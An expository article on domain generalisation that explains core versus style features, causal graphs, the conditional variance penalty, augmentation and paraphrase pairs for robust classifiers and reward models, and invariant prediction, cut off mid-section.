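# Core and style features in domain generalisation, and whether models can be made to ignore style shifts

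## Core features, style features and domains

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model under some conditions so that it predicts well under others, for which no training data are available. The problem arises because a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, can do very well on its training data by relying on features that are associated with the class only in those data. Researchers call these style features, and call features that are associated with the class under all conditions core features. Most of the work is on images, and some is on text and tabular data such as medical records.

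Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, built a simple example of the failure. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to tell whether the person in a photograph wears glasses, using images from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. Before training, they lowered the quality of the photographs with glasses through stronger JPEG compression, which the human eye hardly notices, and left the others unchanged. The network made no errors on the training photographs and 2% errors on new photographs prepared in the same way. When they reversed the link, so that the photographs without glasses had the lower quality, the same network's error rate rose to 65%.

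Random guessing gets about half wrong. The network did worse, because it mostly followed compression when glasses and compression indicated different answers.

The researchers introduced that link themselves, but they also cite one that arose by accident. Earlier studies had reported good results in predicting a person's gender from pictures of the iris. Accuracy dropped on pictures of people without cosmetics, because the classifiers had mostly learned to detect make-up. Mascara thickens and darkens the eyelashes, and the software that cuts out the iris leaves bits of eyelash in the picture.

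### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, the definition used in *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of causal methods. In medicine, the chemicals a laboratory uses and the diet and genes of local people can all change the relationship between patient measurements and diagnoses, so a diagnostic tool built at one centre may do badly at another (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026, *Rural Readiness*). For text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as two domains with the same task.

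Ordinary training ignores these boundaries. It pools all the data and picks the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in this sum separates a feature that helps everywhere from one that helps only in the training data. In the eyeglasses example compression lowered the sum, so the network used it, and for photographs from the same source that was a perfectly good choice. It's only the reversal that turns it into a mistake.

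*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain generalisation as learning from labelled data in several training domains, then making predictions in a test domain from which the learner has seen no data. Domain adaptation is easier because the learner also has inputs from the test domain, usually without labels. Training a diagnostic model for a new hospital is domain adaptation if the hospital provides scans in advance, even undiagnosed ones, and domain generalisation if it provides none.

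The difference matters because unlabelled scans show how the inputs have changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that without them, one has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the test domain, and different methods assume different things. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the training populations are identical and the new population is very different from them, there is little reason to expect anything learned from the old ones to carry over, however many there are. A milder version of this problem is an unseen shift direction, a way in which the data can change at test time but did not change between the training domains. For example, data from ten hospitals that all use the same scanner cannot show what happens when the scanner changes.

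### What makes a feature core

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the distinction precise in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*. They looked for components of the input, $X^{ci}$, whose distribution given the class, $P(X^{ci} \mid Y)$, is the same in every domain, and called them conditional invariant components. The rest of the input may also be associated with the class within a domain, but that association can differ between domains.

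Their method was for domain adaptation. The test domain had no labels, so they couldn't directly check whether the distributions given the class matched across domains. Instead, they searched only linear combinations of the input features, reweighted the labelled training data by class, and adjusted the combinations and weights until the resulting components had the same overall distribution in both domains. They proved that, under some conditions on how the classes differ, the components' distributions given the class then match too, and the weights give how common each class is in the test domain.

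Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took over the distinction, dropped the general restriction to linear combinations and introduced the names core and style; a journal version of their paper followed in 2021. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) credits these two papers with first assuming that such components exist. The definitions are these:

- A core feature is a latent feature whose distribution, given the class, stays the same across domains.
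- A style feature is a latent feature whose distribution, given the class, can change across domains.
- A style shift is a change in the distribution of the style features, given the class, between training and use.

"Latent" means that nobody measures the feature directly. The model receives pixels or words, in which both kinds of feature are mixed.

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example using handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one domain, an even digit is red with probability 0.75 and an odd digit with probability 0.25. In the other domain, these probabilities are swapped. Colour is therefore a style feature, and the shape of the digit is a core feature. A classifier that calls every red digit even and every green digit odd is right 75% of the time in the first domain and 25% in the second. Someone with data only from the first domain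 could not tell from those data that colour is the unreliable feature.

A useful core feature has to be stable across domains and differ between classes. In a two-class problem, a feature with the same distribution in both classes can be perfectly stable across domains but carry no information about the class. Gong and colleagues explicitly exclude such "trivial" solutions.

Sheth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of style shift, correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, familiar styles go with different classes, as when the photographs without glasses are compressed instead of those with glasses. In a diversity shift, the styles are new. For example, a model trained on photographs of horses may be given a rendition of a horse, meaning a drawing, painting, sketch or other non-photographic picture. A method that handles one kind of shift may not handle the other.

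### The causal graph

Why should some features be stable and others not? Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen answer with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It describes how an image comes about:

1. The domain $D$ influences which classes turn up. A specialist hospital sees more sick people than a village surgery.
2. The class $Y$ goes with a particular object, for instance a particular person. The ID variable records which one, so that several data points with the same ID show the same object.
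3. Class and identity together determine the core features, $C = k_{\text{core}}(Y, \text{ID})$.
4. Class, identity and chance determine the style features, and an outside intervention $\Delta$ shifts them: $S = k_{\text{style}}(Y, \text{ID}, \varepsilon) + \Delta$.
5. Core and style features together produce the image, $X = k_x(C, S)$.

The class causes the image through both core features $C$ and style features $S$. An intervention here is any change from outside this process, such as a new camera or a different compression setting, and its distribution can vary with the domain. The graph has an arrow from interventions to $S$ but none to $C$, so the distribution of $C$ stays the same when the domain changes. This is an assumption about the world, and the graph itself is not evidence for it.

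The graph also shows why models readily rely on style features, which may correlate with the class either because the class influences them directly or because the domain influences both. One of the paper's experiments uses stick figures of adults and children, with height as the core feature and movement as the style feature. The children move a lot and the adults stand still. This could result from where the pictures came from, since people photograph children at play and adults in more static postures. Movement then predicts age very well in these pictures but fails for pictures of dancing adults.

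In this graph the class causes the image, and the classifier infers the class from the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In their example, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movement that produces the image. Not every task is anticausal. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede that when a human labels an existing picture, the picture is a cause of the label. Their graph fits better when the label refers to the object actually in front of the camera. For text tasks, Grunenwald and colleagues treat a film's genre as a cause of its plot description, but a book review's content as a cause of whether readers find it helpful.

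The direction has a practical consequence. When the class is the cause, the stable quantity is $P(X \mid Y)$, while a classifier needs $P(Y \mid X)$, and Bayes' rule ties the two together through the frequency of the classes:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}.$$

A model that uses only core features may still need correcting in a new domain. Suppose a shadow on a scan appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it, at every hospital. The shadow is a core feature. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.89. At a hospital where one in ten has it, the probability is 0.47. Grunenwald and colleagues make the same point about methods that require one best predictor for all domains. In anticausal tasks, this requirement makes sense if class proportions are stable, but it conflicts with Bayes'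 rule if they aren't.

In Gong and colleagues' 2016 graph, the domain is observed. Each data point is labelled with its domain, so one can compare a feature's distribution, given the class, across domains. This comparison is impossible in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's 2017 graph, where the domain is latent. For example, the images might come from many hospitals, with no record of which hospital each came from.

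The ID variable takes its place. Two pictures of the same person with the same class label share their core features, by step 3 above, so any difference between them must be style. The method needs IDs for only a small fraction of the images. But it depends heavily on step 3. If the task is to tell children from adults by height, and a child grows between two photographs, the pair will make height look like a style feature when it is a core one.

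### Worst-case risk and the word "adversarial"

An average over the training data is the wrong yardstick for a model that will meet new conditions. The usual replacement is worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over a stated set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible test distributions, and the aim is to find the predictor that makes it as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_F\big[\ell(Y, f(X))\big].$$

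In the coloured digits example, suppose the scans are so poor that judging by shape gives 30% errors in both domains, while judging by colour gives 25% errors in the first domain and 75% in the second. Of these two rules, someone who trains on the first domain alone will choose colour. Someone who minimises worst-case risk over both domains will choose shape, which raises the error rate in the first domain by five percentage points. Protecting against a shift in this way usually means more errors when no shift occurs.

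The result then depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. Grunenwald and colleagues take the maximum over all possible domains. Another line of research uses all distributions within a small distance of the training distribution, which suits adversarial examples, images altered by tiny pixel changes so that a classifier gets them wrong. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen allow only the distributions that style shifts can produce, up to a chosen size. They measure the size against the natural variation of style among pictures of the same object, so a noticeable change in brightness can count as small if brightness already varied a lot in training. If the permitted size grows without limit, the classifier must work under any style.

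In this literature, an adversarial shift is the allowed shift that hurts the model most, whether or not anyone chooses it on purpose. Dwork and colleagues use "adversarially chosen domains" in this sense, and their motivating case is a rural clinic with no attacker. Such a shift can be large and obvious, unlike the pixel changes in adversarial examples. Dwork and colleagues also warn that "adversarial" has a separate use, for training methods meant to make features similar across domains. In domain-adversarial training, for example, a network learns features from which a second network cannot tell which domain an input came from.

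### What counts as style depends on the task

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask in a footnote whether an elephant that isn't grey is still an elephant. The answer depends on what the classifier is for, and two classifiers with different uses could be trained on the same photographs. For a camera that counts animals in a reserve, grey is a good cue for elephants and will probably remain one. For an app that names animals in picture books, grey will fail as a cue when an elephant is drawn in other colours.

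Their own experiments contain a second example. In the experiment with image compression, the model has to detect glasses. In another experiment it has to tell men from women, and the training photographs show mostly men with glasses and women without. Glasses are then a style feature that the model ought to ignore.

Whether a feature is core or style depends on the class and on the range of domains, which somebody has to choose. A feature is certainly style if its link to the class changed between recorded domains. If the link stayed the same, the feature might be core, or the link might just not have changed yet. For example, a thousand photographs of grey elephants don't show whether grey is core or style.

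Researchers disagree about how to handle style features. Some use repeated views of the same object and add an invariance penalty, a term in the training loss that penalises changes in predictions across styles or domains. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance penalty is an example. Others use labelled domains and look for a single predictor that is optimal in all of them, as in invariant risk minimisation. Others train on so many styles that no style is reliably associated with any class. Some prefer to use style because it is often informative about the class, and a model may be able to infer the direction of that relationship in a new domain.

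## Learning what to ignore from repeated views of one object

Two photographs of the same person can differ in lighting, pose, background and image quality. These differences don't affect whether the person is an adult or a child, so a model that classifies one photograph as "adult" and the other as "child" must be relying on something it should ignore. Anyone with such pairs can correct the model without knowing which camera took each photograph, or even what changed between them.

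The main argument for learning from repeated views is that they are more common than useful domain labels. Domain labels are often missing, and those that exist may not divide the data by style. For example, a hospital's name is a poor guide to style if the hospital has three different scanners. By contrast, archives hold several scans of one patient, several recordings of one speaker and neighbouring frames of one video, and a researcher can also make a second view by editing the first.

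Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, compare such pairs to class labels. It's very hard to define what makes something a picture of a dog, but easy to label some pictures of dogs. Similarly, it's hard to list every style feature in advance, but easy to photograph the same dog on grass and then on a paved road.

### The conditional variance penalty

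Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call their method conditional variance regularisation, or CoRe. Since two images with the same class and the same ID share their core features, any difference between a model's predictions for them comes from style. The method penalises that difference in four steps:

1. Put all data points with the same class and the same ID into one group. This sorts $n$ data points into $m$ groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, most of which usually have a single member.
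2. Compute the logit $f_\theta(x_i)$ of each data point, the raw score that a model with weights $\theta$ produces before turning it into a probability.
3. Within each group $G_j$, compute the mean logit and the variance $V_j$, which is the average squared distance from that mean.
4. Average the variances over all groups, multiply by a weight $\lambda$, and add the result to the ordinary training loss.

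The model then minimises

$$L(\theta) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_m}{m},$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the average loss that ordinary training minimises on its own.

Suppose a model that detects glasses gives logits of 2 and −1 (probabilities of 88% and 27%) for two photographs of one woman, who wears glasses in both. Each logit is 1.5 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. If training moves the logits to 1 and 0, the variance falls to 0.25. A person with only one photograph adds nothing to the penalty, so if everyone has only one photograph, the method is identical to ordinary training.

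A model that gives every image the same logit also has a penalty of zero. The ordinary loss rules this out, because such a model can't tell the classes apart.

It matters that the groups are objects and not whole classes. The variance of the predictions has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(f_\theta(X)) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f_\theta(X) \mid Y, \text{ID})\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(X) \mid Y, \text{ID}]\big).$$

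The first part is variation among views of the same object, and the second is variation between objects, which a classifier needs. A standard penalty on large weights shrinks both, while CoRe mainly shrinks the first. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried penalising the variance among all images of a class and, separately, among all images, but neither penalty reduced errors under a style shift.

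They tested some variants too: the variance of the loss in place of the variance of the logit, and the square root of either. On a small set of photographs the four versions had error rates between 15.1% and 15.6%, against 18.1% for ordinary training, so the choice hardly matters in practice. (Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, uses nearly the same penalty.)

### Guarantees for large and small shifts

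Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved two theorems about the penalty, one for style shifts of any size in a simple kind of model, and one for general models when the shifts are small.

For large shifts, they assume that the style features $S$ act on the image linearly, so that $X = k_x(C) + WS$ for some matrix $W$, while the core features $C$ may act in any smooth way. The classifier is a logistic regression, whose logit is $X^\top\theta$. Three further conditions apply:

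- Among views of the same object, style varies at least a little in every direction.
- The $q$ style features have linearly independent effects on the image ($W$ has full rank).
- As the dataset grows, the number of extra views, beyond the first of each object, is at least $q$ with a probability that approaches one.

Under these conditions, ordinary training has an infinite worst-case risk when the style can shift without limit. CoRe with an infinitely large $\lambda$ approaches the lowest worst-case risk that any logistic regression on these images can have.

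The reason is fairly simple. The logit splits into a core part and a style part:

$$X^\top\theta = k_x(C)^\top\theta + S^\top v, \qquad v = W^\top\theta .$$

The vector $v$ contains the model's sensitivity to each style feature. If any entry of $v$ is nonzero, a large enough shift in that feature can make the logit arbitrarily wrong and the logistic loss arbitrarily large, so only models with $v = 0$ have a finite worst-case risk. Ordinary training gives exactly $v = 0$ with probability zero. Two views of one object, with styles $S$ and $S'$, share the same core features, so their logits differ by $(S - S')^\top v$. An infinite penalty on this difference forces it to be zero for every pair, and if the style differences span all $q$ dimensions, $v$ must be zero. Minimising the ordinary loss then selects the best model among those with $v = 0$.

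If the core features are faint, as in a blurred scan, a model that uses only those features will make many mistakes. The theorem guarantees only that no other model does better in the worst case.

For small shifts, the question is how large $\lambda$ should be. Let $\xi$ be the permitted size of the shift. It is a squared distance, so $\sqrt\xi$ is roughly how many within-object standard deviations the style may move. The theorem is

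$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_F[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\ell] \;+\; \sqrt{\xi}\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sd}(\ell \mid Y, \text{ID})\big] \;+\; O(\max\{\xi, \zeta\}),$$

where $F_0$ is the training distribution, sd is the standard deviation, and $\zeta$ is an upper bound on how much style varies within an object. On the right is the ordinary loss plus a CoRe penalty, in the version that uses the standard deviation of the loss, with weight $\lambda = \sqrt\xi$. If the average loss is 0.30, its standard deviation among views of one object is 0.5, and the permitted shift is $\xi = 0.04$, then the worst-case risk is about $0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.40$.

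This works because the loss changes at a nearly constant rate over small changes in style. The spread of the loss among existing views indicates that rate, and multiplying the spread by $\sqrt\xi$ scales it to the size of the shift. The proof requires the loss to be a smooth function of the shift, with a bounded second derivative. If the shift is larger, or style varies a lot within objects, the error in this approximation can dominate. The theorem also assumes infinite data, while a real dataset gives only a noisy estimate of the penalty.

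In practice nobody knows $\xi$, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest raising $\lambda$ until the error on held-out data from the training conditions starts to increase considerably. This gives the most protection possible for a fixed loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy gained and lost

In four experiments, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen linked a style feature to the class in the training images, then reversed or broke that link in a second test set. The table shows the error rates.

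| Task | Style feature | Ordinary training, no shift | CoRe, no shift | Ordinary training, shifted | CoRe, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image compression | 2% | 13% | 65% | 28% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2.0% | 5.9% | 38.5% | 24.1% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 3% | 4% | 41% | 9% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 24% | about 30% | 53% | about 30% |

In every experiment, CoRe made fewer errors under the shift but more errors without it, so whether it is worth using depends on how often the shift occurs. In the glasses experiment, CoRe has the lower overall error rate only if at least 23% of future photographs come from the reversed condition. The threshold is about 21% for men and women and for horses and elephants, and only 3% for the stick figures. These thresholds treat all errors alike. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case would choose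 CoRe even if the shift were much rarer.

The clearest success was with the stick figures, which took only 50 pairs of images, each pair showing the same figure in slightly different positions. These images are also the most artificial, with one obvious core feature and one style feature.

The glasses experiment is harder. The training set had 20,000 photographs, and 5,000 of them counted as extra views of someone already in the set. Photographs of the same person differ in many ways besides compression, and the penalty has to act on all these differences at once. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with narrower pairs, each made up of a photograph with glasses and a recompressed copy. The error rate on the shifted photographs fell from 28% to 13%.

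Ordinary training on the same recompressed copies didn't help, because all the copies showed people with glasses at low quality and so preserved the misleading link. The elephant experiment shows the effect of pairing even more clearly. The researchers added greyscale copies of 250 elephant photographs, which on their own are further evidence that elephants are grey. When each copy was paired with its original, the model learned that an elephant's slight colouring makes no difference, and it then did about as well on reddish-brown elephants and grey horses as on the original photographs. Both methods used the same images, so the useful information was in the pairing.

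In the experiment with men and women, the training set had 16,982 photographs, with 500 extra views. The table gives results for extra views split evenly between men and women. When all 500 showed men instead, CoRe's error rate under the shift rose from 24.1% to 35.7%, and its error rate without a shift rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Ordinary training's error rate under the shift also rose, from 38.5% to 49.4%.

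The small network seems to cause part of the increase in error without a shift. With features from Inception V3, a larger network already trained on a big image collection, CoRe lowered the error rate under the shift from 30.3% to 21.7% and raised the error rate without a shift only from 5.5% to 5.9%.

The penalty can help even without a planned shift. In another experiment, each training set had fewer than 300 photographs of ten people, and the task was again to detect glasses. With so few people, some backgrounds or hairstyles appear with glasses by chance. Across five such sets, error rates on new people were between 18.1% and 26.0% with ordinary training, and between 14.8% and 21.5% with CoRe.

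All these comparisons are with ordinary training alone, because competing methods need domain labels and these datasets have none. CoRe can't be tested on other datasets because they don't include the IDs it needs.

### Pairs made by augmentation

Many standard datasets lack IDs. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore treated every image as a separate object and made further views of it by randomly altering its style inside the network. Altering existing data to make new views is called augmentation, and for images it usually means cropping, flipping, rotating or distorting the colours.

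Can a model learn the right distinction from pairs of this kind, without even class labels? Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that it can under certain conditions. In their model, latent variables $c$ (content) and $s$ (style) produce an image $x = f(c, s)$. Augmentation produces a second image $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, in which the content is exactly the same and a random selection of the style variables has changed. The theorem assumes the following:

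- The function $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image fully determines its latent variables.
- The latent variables are continuous, and practically every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes, it can take any value in some range around the old one.

The model also has to know how many content variables there are. Call this number $n_c$. An encoder $g$, a function that turns each image into $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, then minimises

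$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big] - H(g(x)).$$

The first term brings the encodings of the two views of an image together. The second, the entropy $H$, is highest when encodings spread as evenly as possible over the available range. According to the theorem, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the encoding keeps everything about the content and nothing else about the image.

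The proof relies on the two terms ruling out different kinds of encoder. An encoder that captures only content can make the first term zero, because content never changes within a pair, and can also spread its codes perfectly evenly. Since both terms can be optimal at once, every optimal encoder must achieve both. If an encoder depended on style anywhere, some pairs would get different codes, and the first term would exceed zero. If it dropped part of the content, it would no longer satisfy the conditions for a perfectly even spread. The entropy term serves the same purpose as the ordinary loss in CoRe, since without it the encoder could give every image the same code.

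Earlier theorems of this type mostly required the latent variables to be independent. This one allows content to influence style, as when children move more than adults. It also helps explain why contrastive learning works. This popular method trains image models without labels by pulling two views of one image together and pushing different images apart. With very many images, pushing images apart has the same effect as the entropy term.

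In this theorem, "content" means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. This differs slightly from "core", because the theorem doesn't involve classes. If no augmentation changes the background colour, then background colour is content, even if it is a style feature for the task. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about this for medical images in particular, because whoever chooses the augmentations also chooses, perhaps without noticing, what the model will ignore.

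Their experiments show that the choice can easily go wrong. They rendered images of seven kinds of object, including teapots, hares and dragons, while controlling position, rotation, lighting and colour. When they made pairs by changing the latent variables directly, a simple classifier could always identify the kind of object from the encoding, scoring 1.00. When they made pairs by editing the finished images, as people do in practice, the score was 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with small crops alone, and 1.00 with both.

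Small crops alone failed because every crop of an image still has the same background colour, so the network could match the two views by that colour without learning any shapes. The score for reading background colour from those encodings was also 1.00. In theory, the encodings should have captured the kind of object as well, since cropping doesn't change it. But the theorem describes a perfect minimum with unlimited data, and a real network can stop at an easier solution.

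### Fewer and less exact pairs

The theorem requires infinitely many pairs with exactly matching content, but later work has studied small numbers of imperfect pairs. Bai and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss while requiring the model to make the same prediction for both members of each pair. For a linear model with weights $\theta$ and a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, this means $\theta^\top(x - x') = 0$, so the weights must be orthogonal to $x - x'$. Ideally, each pair removes the influence of one style feature, so ten style features need ten pairs.

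Real pairs are noisy. A patient scanned on two X-ray machines will not stand in exactly the same way each time, and if the scans also differ slightly in a core feature, a strict constraint suppresses that too. For linear causal models, Bai and colleagues proved that the error in a new domain is at most the error in the training domains plus a term that depends on how diverse and accurate the pairs are. More pairs therefore add little if they all differ in the same respect.

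Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, applied the idea to whole neural networks, with pairs that often made up less than 3% of the training data. To stop a model from using gender to predict hair colour, for example, they made gender-swapped portraits with image-editing software. Each training step first brings the network's internal representations of the two members of a pair closer together, while keeping different classes at least a set distance apart. It then makes an ordinary training update, which is smaller if the network still gives contradictory predictions for too many pairs. The training data don't have to contain any counterexamples to the misleading link, whereas methods that search for counterexamples and give them more weight need the data to include some.

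*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that training on machine-edited examples may fail to make a model ignore the intended feature if the editing process relies on guesses about each example's context.

### The same content in different words

In text, the counterpart to the second photograph is a paraphrase. Language models can produce thousands of paraphrases, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups used them to train language models and reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to pick or reinforce good ones. If the reward model gives higher scores to a particular style, the language model will learn to produce that style.

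In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found an example in RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to prefer the better of two responses. In all the mathematics questions, the correct response put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

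They then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ as the human rating and $x$ as the prompt, the loss is

$$\big(R(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

This is CoRe with groups of two. For two numbers, the squared difference is four times the variance. With scores of 2 and −1, for example, the squared difference is 9 and the variance is 2.25. The researchers tested the result on the original benchmark and on a version altered in 28 ways, including typing errors, added quotation marks and changes of format, and the table gives the accuracy on each.

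| Type of prompt | Original, standard training | Original, with penalty | Altered, standard training | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues stress that the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy for difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original prompts. Accuracy on altered prompts rises by 3 to 4 points in three categories, while for safety prompts the penalised model is less accurate on both the original and altered versions. The trade-off resembles the one in the image experiments, but the benefit is smaller.

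As with the elephants, the pairing helped more than the additional data. A model trained on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples did worse on altered prompts than the penalised model in all four categories, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The penalised reward model was also more useful for picking the best of 64 candidate responses and for picking responses for further training. A judge preferred its results in up to 59% of cases. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so human judges might prefer them by a different margin.

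It's unclear how sensitive reward models are to plain rewording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six existing reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points when another model rewrote every response, which is within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues' standard model lost between 5 and 12 points to paraphrases, but in three of the four categories it lost far more to the other alterations. Recent models still depend somewhat on style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found weak but statistically significant correlations between rewards and how much a response resembles a particular language model's writing, in every reward model it examined. On average, these correlations account for about 1% of the variation in how responses rank.

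*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to teach a reward model which qualities of a response to use and which to ignore. In some training pairs, the responses differ mainly in one quality that should matter, and the better response is labelled the winner. For other pairs, the method takes two responses to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. If the model scores a response higher for having bullet points, the tie label corrects it, because bullet points can't make an irrelevant answer better.

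Training language models on paraphrased questions appears to improve their consistency more than their knowledge. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that such training raised the consistency score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 2.186 to 2.629. The score is based on how much accuracy varies between wordings of a question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator of especially difficult paraphrases. Training on them made Qwen3-8B, another small model, more consistent on questions it could already answer but added little factual knowledge.

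Paraphrase training can also fail completely. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model for answering questions about medical images that was trained only to give the same answer to every wording of a question. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding an ordinary accuracy term to the loss solved the problem, just as the ordinary loss in CoRe rules out a model that always gives the same answer.

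### Variation that the pairs lack

Training on pairs of views of the same object protects a model only against shifts in features that vary within the pairs. The theorem on large shifts therefore requires style to vary in every direction among views of the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen assume that a feature that never varies across views of an object will not vary in future either.

That assumption is doubtful in exactly the cases where domain generalisation matters. Suppose a diagnostic model computes its logit as

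$$2 \times \text{shadow} + 1 \times \text{brightness} + 3 \times \text{scanner effect},$$

and each patient has two scans from the same machine that differ only in brightness. The penalty drives the weight on brightness towards zero. The scanner effect is the same in both scans and cancels out, so its weight of 3 stays, however large $\lambda$ is. It may even grow, because the model now has one feature fewer to predict with. A new scanner that changes this effect by one unit then moves every logit by 3.

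Repeated views of an object often come from a single domain, as when one hospital takes all of a patient's scans or one photographer takes all the pictures at a wedding. The views don't need domain labels, but some objects must be viewed in more than one domain to show which features change between domains.

The same limit appears in work on text. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) treats several captions of one image as repeated views and bounds how much a change of caption can affect the model. The bound covers only captions that deviate from the common meaning in the same directions as the existing captions. *DARC* (2026) uses rewritten responses to measure how unstable a reward model's scores are. Some of these rewrites keep the tone and style of the original. The paper notes that they may preserve the feature the reward model overvalues, so it adds others that standardise length, formatting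 and flattering or apologetic phrases.

Some evidence suggests that protection spreads further than the theory guarantees. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model only on paraphrases, yet in three of four categories it became more accurate on a set of alterations that were mostly of other kinds. One of these alterations inserts the better response before the prompt and then instructs the model to ignore it. A heavier penalty reduced the damage even from this change, which is nothing like a paraphrase. In *Hallucination-R1*, the gain in consistency also held for paraphrases written by other language models. But these are all changes of wording or layout around the same content, and nobody has shown how far the effect extends.

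The more dependable remedy is to choose pairs that reflect the expected shift. Bai and colleagues propose X-raying a few patients on two machines, or putting a few samples under two microscopes. Somebody must know that the machines differ only in ways that don't matter for the diagnosis, but they don't need to know what those ways are. If an expert can name the irrelevant feature, editing software can change it directly. Without either kind of knowledge, Bai and colleagues think the problem is probably infeasible.

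Narrow and broad pairs also protect against different style shifts. In the glasses experiment, the pairs that differed only in compression worked best, but they contain no information about changes in lighting, pose or background, and someone had to suspect that compression was a problem before making them.

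## Learning what to ignore from several labelled domains

If each patient visits only one hospital, researchers can't find a scanner's effect by comparing scans of the same patient from different hospitals. But if they know which hospital each scan came from, they can check whether the scanner effect is equally associated with disease at every hospital. A feature whose association with the class differs between hospitals may well be style, although other differences, such as how common the disease is, can also change the association. A feature whose association holds at every hospital is the best candidate for a core feature that the data can provide.

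Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that researchers usually destroy this evidence by pooling and shuffling their data before training. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those photographed in another. The pooled photographs show that cows and grass go together, but hide the fact that the strength of the link varies between countries. That variation is a reason to distrust the link, whereas a cow's shape is the same in both countries.

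*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes a broader argument from the history of science. The path of a falling body depends on its starting position and velocity, but not on the lighting or the temperature of nearby objects, and physicists find laws partly by working out what makes no difference. A good fit to one set of data can't show what makes no difference. Newtonian mechanics is false, yet it fits everyday observations very well because its predictions at everyday speeds nearly match those of relativity.

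### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. Their method looks for the direct causes of a number $Y$ among measured variables $X_1, \dots, X_p$, such as the activity levels of genes. It assumes that in every domain $d$

$$Y^d = \mu + X^d\gamma^* + \varepsilon^d,$$

where the coefficients $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for some set $S^*$ of the variables. The noise $\varepsilon^d$ is independent of the variables in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in every domain. The variables themselves may have any distribution.

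The direct causes of $Y$ meet this condition as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. An intervention on a cause changes $Y$, but the equation relating $Y$ to its causes stays the same. An effect of $Y$ is a less reliable predictor because an intervention on the effect can break its link to $Y$.

The procedure has four steps:

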